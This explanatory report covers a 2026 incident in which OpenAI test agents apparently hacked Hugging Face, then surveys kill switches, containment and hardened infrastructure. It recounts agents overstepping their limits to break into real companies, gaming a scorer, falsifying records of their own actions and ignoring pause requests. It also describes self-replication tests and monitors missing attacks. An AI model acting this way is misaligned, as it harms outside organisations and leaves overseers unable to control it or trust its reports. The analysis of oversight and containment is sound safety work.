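The agents' aim was surprisingly petty. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read about the test online, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. Based on the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In an AI classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 were interested in information about the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions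 or records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face reached a similar view from outside. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its judgement that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the answer was correct. It did not include the scorer the agents had anticipated, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting what they already had.

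### Who noticed, and how long it took to stop them

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, using software that applies AI to find suspicious patterns among routine security records. It locked the agents out on 13 July. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers.

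OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and the dates in OpenAI's own reports support this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
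| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advise that they need not stop it |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service and it fails. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the message board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until it locks them out |
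| 19 July | Agents gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster, an alert goes off, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models, and finds and stops one more version on the last day |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and more than three weeks from the June alert, to realise that its agents were responsible. Staff had seen the behaviour in late May and June but had not understood its significance. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

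Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, though the remaining agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems the next day.

### Hostile, or indifferent to limits?

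An agent is hostile if its aims include harming or overpowering people. The agents at Hugging Face do not appear to have been hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent had a key that could have shut down or deleted working servers, but decided not to use it because of the risk. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and a third vetoed this as manipulation of a real person.

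The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part, but most went ahead. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it too. Another hesitated to run commands on a real company's computers until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none alerted one.

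The agents were therefore rogue AI but not hostile, because they pursued a test score without regard to limits. LeCun's explanation of this year's incidents is that agents did what their designers built them to do. That fits their pursuit of the score, but it fits their disregard for limits less well, because their instructions allowed them to use only the named flaw.

During the attack, it mattered little to Hugging Face whether the intruder was hostile or indifferent, since either kind would have taken the same keys. The difference matters more for what happens afterwards. Some of the agents that lost access decided to wait, but a hostile agent would have had reason to leave hidden ways back in and to use its access for something worse than cheating.

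What an AI wants also affects whether deterrence or trade can keep people safe. Salib and Goldstein's bargain depends on an AI that fears deletion and wants resources of its own. Many agents in July risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from the experiment. They may not have given up much, since most had already concluded that their own attempt was worth little. Still, threatening to switch them off would have been a weak deterrent, and they wanted nothing that a trading partner could usefully have offered. Better security or an earlier shutdown would have stopped them.

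### What the test conditions change

OpenAI ran the test with several safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. The agents lacked the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in public products, and no one was monitoring their written reasoning. Their task called for hacking, and there was a good chance that it was impossible. Some agents had several days to keep trying. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user's AI agent will attack a company.

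OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the test. It says this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying the incident and had used what it learned to improve some of its monitors. The outside investigators tested neither claim.

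Safeguards that cut the share of agents that would attack by a factor of 100 are valuable, but the number of attackers left depends on how many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 100 would attack outside systems without safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. A company running a million agents would still have 100 attackers.

The missing safeguards are also no reason to doubt the agents' abilities. OpenAI intended the test environment to be sealed, and the agents got out by finding flaws that its makers didn't know about. Developers will keep testing models with safeguards off because they can't otherwise learn what the models can do, so these conditions will recur each time a company builds a stronger model.

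Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine (26 June to 13 July) and could remove confidential information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the restricted dates, which exclude the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

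The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such investigations should establish, including whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation into the Hugging Face incident did not cover that question. It is the most important question for judging how far an indifferent agent would go, and nobody has answered it publicly.

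### Other breaches in 2026

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have gone outside their tests. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

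Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, which makes the agents' motives harder to judge. An agent told to attack practice targets may be following its instructions when a faulty setup connects it to a real company, and then the error lies with the people who built the test. If the agent has good evidence that the target is real and continues, it resembles the agents at Hugging Face. The agent need not be hostile in either case, and in both an outside organisation suffers from a mistake made in someone else's laboratory.

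The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs during cyber testing. Unlike the two company disclosures, these figures give some idea of frequency. At most about one run in six included such an action. The rate applies to agents working on hacking tasks, and the count doesn't separate trivial breaches of the rules from serious ones. But the behaviour is evidently not limited to one OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

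Developers or testers found these cases in settings they were supposed to be watching. Agents working in ordinary businesses leave fewer records for outsiders to examine, so the number of published incidents is a poor guide to how many have occurred.

### Could an AI system copy itself and survive?

The agents in July ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. That would not stop a system that had copied its own parameters to machines elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of copying self-replication, and they test for it by splitting it into smaller tasks.

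The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests models on 20 kinds of task in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, setting up the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. The models could rent computing power and copy parameters out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. The institute judged that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

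An AI system that can usually complete each step of an escape may still fail in most attempts. If an escape takes four steps and the system completes each one 60 per cent of the time, it completes all four in only about 13 per cent of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 75 per cent. In practice, though, a failed attempt could alert defenders, who would then make the next one harder.

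*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University, reported that two open-weight models made working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The models had software to help them and nobody was trying to stop them, so the test was more like installing a program than escaping from a guarded data centre. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute considered an attempt unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously.

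These results cover models that newer ones have since surpassed. The Hugging Face attack gives more recent evidence on some of the same skills, under conditions that nobody had designed to be easy. The agents gained access to computers that OpenAI had not given them and used those computers to attack a company that was defending itself. Agents whose time was running out also passed their notes to others that had longer to run, so the group kept its knowledge after individual agents stopped. An attacker can persist this way without copying its parameters, as long as someone keeps supplying new agents.

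### Speed, numbers and other people's computers

According to its technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and by early the next morning they had spread through much more of its network. A security team that didn't read its alerts until Monday would have missed that whole stage. Defenders need detection that works within minutes at any hour, and someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it because staff left the test running.

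Large numbers help an attacker even if each agent is mediocre. If 700 agents worked independently and each had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier on a given day, the chance that at least one succeeded that day would be about 50 per cent. If each had a one in 100 chance, success would be almost certain. The true figures would be lower because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things. But the agents in July shared what they found, and one agent's discovery on the morning of 11 July drew in hundreds of others within hours. OpenAI concludes that defenders need several independent barriers, so that finding one flaw is not enough.

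Such a group may also have no leader whose removal would end the attack. The agents kept fighting after losing their coordinators, even though they often got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. An AI population of the kind Karnofsky describes could be just as disorganised and still be difficult to stop, because defenders would have to find every part of it.

Defenders would also need to find whatever the attackers left behind. When OpenAI erased the first message board, its agents had a new one within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of an internal service. The records that investigators rely on may also be unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications looked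 like small experiments meant to deceive the scorer, but an agent trying to deceive people could use the same ability.

Finally, the attack passed through organisations that had no part in OpenAI's tests. The agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open, and used it as a base. They stored stolen material in an account belonging to another company's user. Modal says the attack did not compromise its own platform, so a provider can keep its systems secure and still host part of an attack. OpenAI could not have prevented these steps by improving its own passwords. Hugging Face had no authority over the machines the attackers came from, so it had to ask Modal to shut the agents out. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately until 20 July,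 when they compared the stolen keys each had found and realised they were investigating the same attack.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents had left tens of thousands of messages where their developer could read them, and they rarely tried to hide from people. Defences that depend on such carelessness would fail against a hostile AI system that expected to be watched.

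## Can an AI system that has escaped be shut down?

People can shut down an escaped AI system fairly easily if they know where it is running and control the machines, as OpenAI did in July. Once a system has copied itself to other people's machines, someone has to find and stop every copy. Switching off networks or electricity could affect many copies at once, but it would also cut off people who need those services to live.

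### What an operator can switch off

In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt an AI agent's actions. Whoever deployed the agent can interrupt it by cutting off its computing power.

An operator can also start with a smaller step, which is to block the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to get into other systems. An agent without credentials may keep running, but it can do much less. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that works this way. According to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order to stop holds even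 if the agent tries to evade it.

If blocking credentials isn't enough, the operator can turn off the servers that run the agent, and finally the whole data centre. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare such measures to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. They point out that the people who control a switch are often not the ones who built the AI. These examples show how the side effects grow:

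| Measure | Who can usually take it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one agent's credentials | The company using the agent | That agent's legitimate work |
| Block access to a model | The model's developer | The work of every customer who relies on it |
| Disconnect a data centre | The data centre's owner | All other programs running there |
| Block a range of network addresses | Network companies | Other traffic to and from those addresses |

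Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks a kill switch "probably would work on a lot of AIs for now". In Zee News' *‘Before a swarm hacks the internet’*, he adds that data centres are so large that they would need many switches, but that this is feasible while a system stays in one physical location. He warns that the switches may soon stop working, because a swarm of agents might have hacked its way across the internet before anyone used them.

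Papernot compares that situation to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device, because any copy they missed could start spreading again. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. With 100 copies, they have about a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. With 1,000, the chance is about 0.004 per cent, and they would miss ten on average.

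### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July attack, OpenAI changed how it responds to warnings. Software reads the agents' written reasoning and pages researchers and security engineers when an agent does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. The company now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing.

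On 27 June, staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue, although they could still have misjudged the alert as false. The agents could also take about 80 more actions before the half-hour deadline, at the July attack's average pace of one every 22 seconds. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases.

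The 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring software raises an alert, so a fast response doesn't help if an attack goes unnoticed. Scribner describes a test at Anthropic in which AI monitors examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. The test was at another company and the attacks were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often OpenAI's monitoring would fail.

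It is also unclear whether the companies could switch everything off. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at the Harvard Kennedy School, says in Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act* (2026) that he knows of no public evidence that any AI company has held the equivalent of a fire drill. A shutdown drill would show whether the staff on call have the authority they need and which other services fail when the models stop.

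### Chips that need a licence

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a more powerful switch in 2024. Each advanced AI chip would check for a valid operating licence and work only if it had one. If an AI system seized a data centre, the authorities could refuse to renew the licences. The chips would then stop when their current licences expired, without a shutdown command that the AI could intercept.

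Scribner still described the scheme as a proposal in September 2026. Versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the check. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones.

Even if an agreement tomorrow required licences for new chips, the chips already in use would keep working without one. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip needs a licence. After three years, the old chips would supply at most an eighth of the total. Licensing would therefore greatly limit a rogue AI's growth, but an eighth of a very large total could still run many copies of it.

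The licences would also create a new target, the issuer's digital keys. An AI that stole them, or persuaded an employee to use them, could keep its own chips running and perhaps switch off everyone else's. A country might also hesitate to buy chips that a foreign licensing office could disable during a trade dispute.

### Should the law require kill switches?

American politicians proposed several kill-switch laws in the second half of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in late July, would require the companies behind the most advanced models to be able to slow or stop them. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Under another bill, the FRONTIER Act, independent experts would check companies' safety procedures and report catastrophic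 risks to the commerce secretary, who could halt the use of a model. According to Mother Jones, neither bill had come to a committee vote by August.

Progress was slow in the autumn. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a different bill, an AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to study a kill switch for advanced AI. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch.

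Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory. He said most AI companies already have ways to turn off their systems, but lawmakers would have to decide on the technical requirements and how to verify and enforce them, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). Competition is one reason not to leave this to the companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Mother Jones that it is very difficult for one company to stop alone. A company that hesitates to use its own switch for fear of losing customers might use it sooner if the law bound its rivals too.

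Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the title points to one objection, that a British switch would not protect Britain from systems built in the United States. The objection holds for systems running abroad, but a British law could still cover data centres in Britain, whoever built the AI inside them.

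Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, thinks the debate is about the wrong problem. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a "very badly engineered" sandbox and would rather see regulators make companies disclose how they build, train and test their models. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the shutdown proposals leave "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Without such rules, a switch could go unused in an emergency because everyone waits for someone else to act, and it could be abused at other times.

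Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads the Georgetown centre, told Fox News in November that no single kill switch would solve every problem. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* quotes her as saying that emergency overrides at different layers could deal with some of them. She is concerned that AI can run on computers outside American jurisdiction, or on computers that nobody else controls.

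Toner's remarks are an argument against relying on a kill switch, but Clark could accept them and still want the law to require one. A legal duty to have a working switch would help in a case like July's, when the developer could stop the agents but was slow to do so. It would help very little against a copy running abroad or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### From one data centre to the power grid

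When an operator can no longer stop a system alone, the authorities can try to contain it by taking away what it needs. Containment targets data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher expects shutting down data centres to harm people least, with the harm increasing roughly in that order. An AI would need all five to operate globally, but it might survive locally with only some of them.

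He divides containment measures into three classes by severity, and suggests different measures for adversarial and accidental incidents.

| | If an AI is resisting control | If control failed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Class 0**: affects at most about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, sealed environments, required human approval |
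| **Class 1**: restricts essential infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, joint action by several countries | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting national networks, limits on computing |
| **Class 2**: shuts down essential infrastructure | Cutting off power and production | Shutdowns in many countries at once, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

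Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. These systems work because separating the parts that drive an accident usually stops it. Engineers can then investigate and restart the system. A circuit-breaker should also fail safe, so that tampering with it disconnects the AI system.

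An adversary would adapt to a known limit, perhaps by staying just below it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalation against adversaries, in which officials deliberately order one step at a time and higher authorities must approve the more severe steps. Each measure stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The best time to act may be just after a capable AI has escaped, while it still runs on a few computers that people can identify. If officials spend that time seeking approval for a mild measure, they may later need a drastic one.

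The jump between classes could also be sudden. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many machines, so shutting down two or three would rarely be enough. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on machines the authorities can reach. An AI spread across home computers could keep running even if every large data centre were shut down.

### Why a contained system could come back

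If people end containment before they have fully neutralised the AI, they face the original danger again with fewer reserves, and the AI may have learned from its failure. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial AI could leave dormant copies to restart when conditions improve. It could also try to deceive or persuade the people working to remove it.

After an accident, neutralising the systems might only require switching off whatever let them coordinate. Machines would then restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers checked them. If the AI is an adversary, the difficulty is proving that none of it is left. OpenAI did not find and stop the last version of its research model until 29 July, even though it was searching inside its own company and there was no sign that the models were hiding from staff. Searching the world's computers would be far harder, and the AI programs that some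 researchers would use to hunt down a rogue AI are still hypothetical.

People could also leave the containment in place, for example by restoring electricity but keeping computers disconnected. Or they could replace all the networks and computers, which would make them almost certain that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the incident had already done damage on a nearly existential scale. If the AI stayed quiet for long enough, people could be very tempted to restore the old machines.

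### Could governments switch off the internet?

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer (2025) examined more drastic technical measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it threatened a catastrophe. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his conclusions concern the hardest cases.

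One of his options is to shut down the internet, and he identifies three technical ways to do it. The first is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws this information, computers elsewhere can no longer reach it. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for about five days in 2011 by ordering internet providers to do this. The order worked because a few companies, all under the government's authority, carried nearly all the traffic. No government has that authority over all the world's networks, and operators elsewhere could restore the routes. Machines inside a disconnected network can also still communicate with each other.

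Governments could instead disrupt the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Websites and email would stop working for most people. An AI that had already stored the numerical addresses could still use them, so the disruption might harm the public more than the AI.

Governments could also cut cables and disconnect the buildings where networks meet. Cutting every undersea cable to a continent would greatly reduce its contact with the rest of the world, but its internal networks would keep working and satellites would still carry some traffic. Hundreds of undersea cables come ashore in many different countries, so one government could not quickly disconnect them all.

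Vermeer concludes that shutting down the internet could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but is unlikely to be fully effective because the internet is widely distributed and has many alternative routes. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown would disrupt an AI, though copies would probably still spread. Both views are plausible, and a partial shutdown might give people time to find copies and fix security flaws. But the people doing that work also use the internet, so they would need another way to send instructions and software fixes before disconnecting it.

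### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme option Vermeer considers is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the computers, communications and power supplies that a rogue AI needs.

The strongest electromagnetic pulses reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside tenfold, leaving 50 volts across the same antenna. Data centres, the main targets, often have solid walls and few windows, so they may be among the better protected buildings.

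Vermeer argues that the plan makes sense only if four assumptions are true. The pulse must damage enough electronics, which nobody can establish without setting one off. The United States must have enough suitable weapons and missiles to deliver them. The attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers must not mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

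The number of weapons depends on how much land the pulses must cover. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. If the targets were spread over 10 per cent of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, covering that area at that strength would take about 150 explosions. Covering all the land would take about 1,500, and covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. The explosions also could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

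Vermeer calls the figure of 150 explosions an extreme notional example. Fewer would be enough if the targets were a limited number of known data centres, but people could probably cut off the electricity to many of those instead, at much less risk. The pulse would offer an advantage mainly if the AI was almost everywhere, and using it then would take the most weapons and harm the most people.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, and that countries should plan together in advance and give priority to preventing such a spread. Gruetzemacher largely agrees, but this is not independent support, since he reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it.

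### Harm to people who depend on the same systems

Even small shutdowns can hurt bystanders. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses that had built their work around a widely used model could stop operating if it suddenly became unavailable. Smaller firms would be especially exposed because they can rarely afford to maintain an alternative. Papernot expects the harm from cutting off computing power to keep growing as hospitals, public offices and companies automate more of their work with AI.

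Larger shutdowns could kill people. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains rely on them. A rapid shutdown of power and other essential infrastructure could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions. The damage would increase with every day it took to neutralise the AI.

He would therefore use each class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Officials would also have to allow for false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the shutdown would cause. Shutting down is worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* / *H*.

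Suppose pausing a company's test would cost $100,000 and could prevent $50 million of damage. The company should pause whenever the alarm has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. An automatic switch or a 30-minute rule is suitable here, because even hundreds of false alarms would cost less than one real attack.

Suppose that shutting down a country's electricity would kill one million people but save ten million if an attack were real. Officials would need to be at least 10 per cent sure that the alarm was genuine. If the shutdown had only an even chance of stopping the AI, they would need to be 20 per cent sure. If the AI threatened all eight billion people and the shutdown were certain to stop it, the threshold would fall to one in 8,000. Officials who acted at that threshold could easily kill millions in a series of false alarms. Gruetzemacher requires very high confidence before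 any Class 2 measure, which guards against this but could delay the order until it was too late. Better detection would reduce both dangers.

These numbers are invented, but they show how dependence on AI can protect a rogue system. As more hospitals and power stations rely on the computers the system uses, *C* rises, and people need stronger evidence to justify switching those computers off. Preparing for shutdowns would lower *C*.

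### Who would decide, and on what evidence?

RAND has run an exercise four times to test how American officials might respond to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants acted as the senior committee that advises the president on national security. In the scenario, called "Robot Insurgency", rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

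The main difficulty was establishing who was responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A president who blamed China might threaten to retaliate, while one who blamed a rogue AI might need China's help to shut down computers on Chinese territory. A mistaken threat could destroy the cooperation needed a day later. A rogue AI would also have good reason to make its attack look like the work of a country.

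The July attack involved a mild version of this problem, since Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until it compared evidence with OpenAI. Finding out was relatively easy because both companies wanted to know, but rival governments might suspect each other of lying.

Many participants in the exercise thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They therefore emphasised options to develop beforehand: faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The scenario determined how far the agents had spread, so the exercise is better evidence about how officials would reason than about whether a real AI could be stopped.

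Little is publicly known about governments' existing plans. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping the United States withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher writes that the public cannot tell whether its plans could handle a nationwide loss of essential infrastructure. He doubts they could, because plans to keep the government running after a catastrophe have had similar difficulties. Stix and colleagues recommend wide-reaching emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect. They also recommend giving AI systems only the permissions they need for their tasks, which would leave fewer places to search if one escaped.

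Governments can sometimes restrict the use of a company's models without a kill-switch law. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, and later lifted the restrictions, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. But that order went to a known company about models it controlled. If an AI had spread to many countries, governments would have to cooperate or interfere with computers on one another's territory.

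Feldgoise and colleagues say that officials ordering any shutdown should establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Officials would also need a way to check that the measure had worked. They can't know the source of a future attack, but they could already list the people who control the main data centres and networks, and find out how many of them can be reached outside working hours.

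## Can infrastructure and society be made hard to attack?

People can make some things very hard to attack, even for a superintelligent AI. A good enough cipher can keep a message secret from any computer, and no program can flip a switch that must be moved by hand. The people who know the cipher's key or stand beside the switch are harder to protect, as is everything else an attacker could damage, from water supplies to biology laboratories.

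### Limits on even a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater present a hypothesis they developed at RAND: a superintelligence would face limits of computation, information and physics, and engineers could use those limits to build reliable safeguards. They reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent, but they don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

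Modern encryption relies on a limit of computation. A common type of key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, which allows about 10⁷⁷ keys. A computer that tested 10³⁰ keys a second would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An attacker would have to find a shortcut or steal the key.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add another defence.

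At first AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, so Alice and Bob move theirs offline. Electronic devices also give off faint signals that someone nearby might read, so they put their equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They also adopt post-quantum algorithms, because a large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. These algorithms rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. But no one has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and a superintelligence might find one.

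The last defence is a one-time pad, a list of random digits that only Alice and Bob have. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 5 and the next digit on the pad is 8. She adds them to get 13 and sends only the last digit, 3. Bob subtracts 8, adds 10 because the result is negative, and gets 5. AIvan sees the 3, but every pad digit was equally likely, so the message could equally well have been any digit from 0 to 9. Intelligence doesn't help, because the intercepted message doesn't contain the information needed to decode it.

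The pad works only if it is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never used twice. Alice also has to get it to Bob safely, probably by hand. This is practical for a launch code or an order to shut down a power station, but not for most internet traffic.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each defence forces an AI to use more time, computing power or energy, and makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack. People would then have time to respond.

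### Where the argument is weak

Human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards this hypothesis relies on. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A Faraday cage does not stop an employee from carrying a memory stick out of the room. Slowing a connection helps little if the secret is short, since a 256-bit key can leak in just over four minutes at one bit a second. An attacker can also bypass encryption by reading the message before the sender encrypts it.

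Mathematical proofs have gaps too, because they describe an idealised machine. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of a memory chip. The program followed the software's rules, but those rules left out the chip's physical behaviour. A superintelligence would presumably find more gaps like this.

Two other objections are that upgrading a country's infrastructure takes years, which may be longer than people have, and that new science could make the upgrades irrelevant. For example, an AI that had invented an unforeseen weapon wouldn't need to read anyone's messages to attack.

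Stuxnet fits the modest version of the hypothesis quite well. The attack took its makers a lot of work, and people eventually found it, but by then it had wrecked many centrifuges. Delay and detection are useful only when people can tolerate the damage done before they notice, and they could not tolerate the damage from an unauthorised missile launch.

The case for protecting a few very important secrets and controls therefore holds despite these objections, but the case for protecting a whole society this way is much weaker. Alice and Bob trust each other and have one message to protect, whereas a national grid has thousands of devices, suppliers and employees, and operators have to keep it running while they secure it.

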